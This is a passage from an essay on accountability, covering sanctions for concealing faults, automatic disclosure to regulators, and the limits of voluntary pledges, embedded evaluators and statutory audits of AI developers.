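Sanctions have to be large enough that an operator can expect to lose by hiding a fault. If hiding it would save £1 million, and outsiders discover such concealment one time in five, the fine has to exceed £5 million. Fining a public agency mostly moves public money around, so it may be better to suspend the score or discipline the managers responsible.

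Disclosure shouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. A flight recorder is useful partly because it starts recording before anyone knows there will be a crash. The agency's software could likewise send every version change and each month's error figures to a regulator automatically. This would stop the agency from choosing not to report a bad month, though it wouldn't reveal why the language model misread a letter.

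### Outside scrutiny of AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models have begun to give outsiders access, mostly on terms the companies themselves agree to. For example, staff of METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. They came from outside OpenAI and published their conclusions, but they had only six days and limited access, and could not penalise anyone.

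Marwala suggests that AI powerful enough to make important decisions can also scrutinise them, and the investigators delegated most of their reading to an OpenAI model. Readers of their report therefore depend on the model's reading, which the investigators could check only in part.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who stays for months can learn much more than one who visits for six days, such as which worrying results the staff investigate and which they ignore. But he may also come to see things as his hosts do, especially if they decide whether he can stay. The pledge is a commitment in Hawley's sense, so the public could fairly complain of betrayal if a company broke it. However, a company can withdraw its pledge, and the pledge is worth much less if evaluators need the company's permission to publish.

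The White House accord on AI is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk damage to its reputation, and only if outsiders found out. Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits required by statute, and a developer can't abandon a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. These audits could still achieve little if the developer chose a friendly auditor or let the auditor see only the model's outputs.

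Even an independent auditor with full access would face Koskinen's problem. The auditor could confirm that a developer had tested its model properly, reported the failures and kept its promises about how it would use the model, but could not vouch for how the model reaches its outputs, because nobody currently understands that fully.
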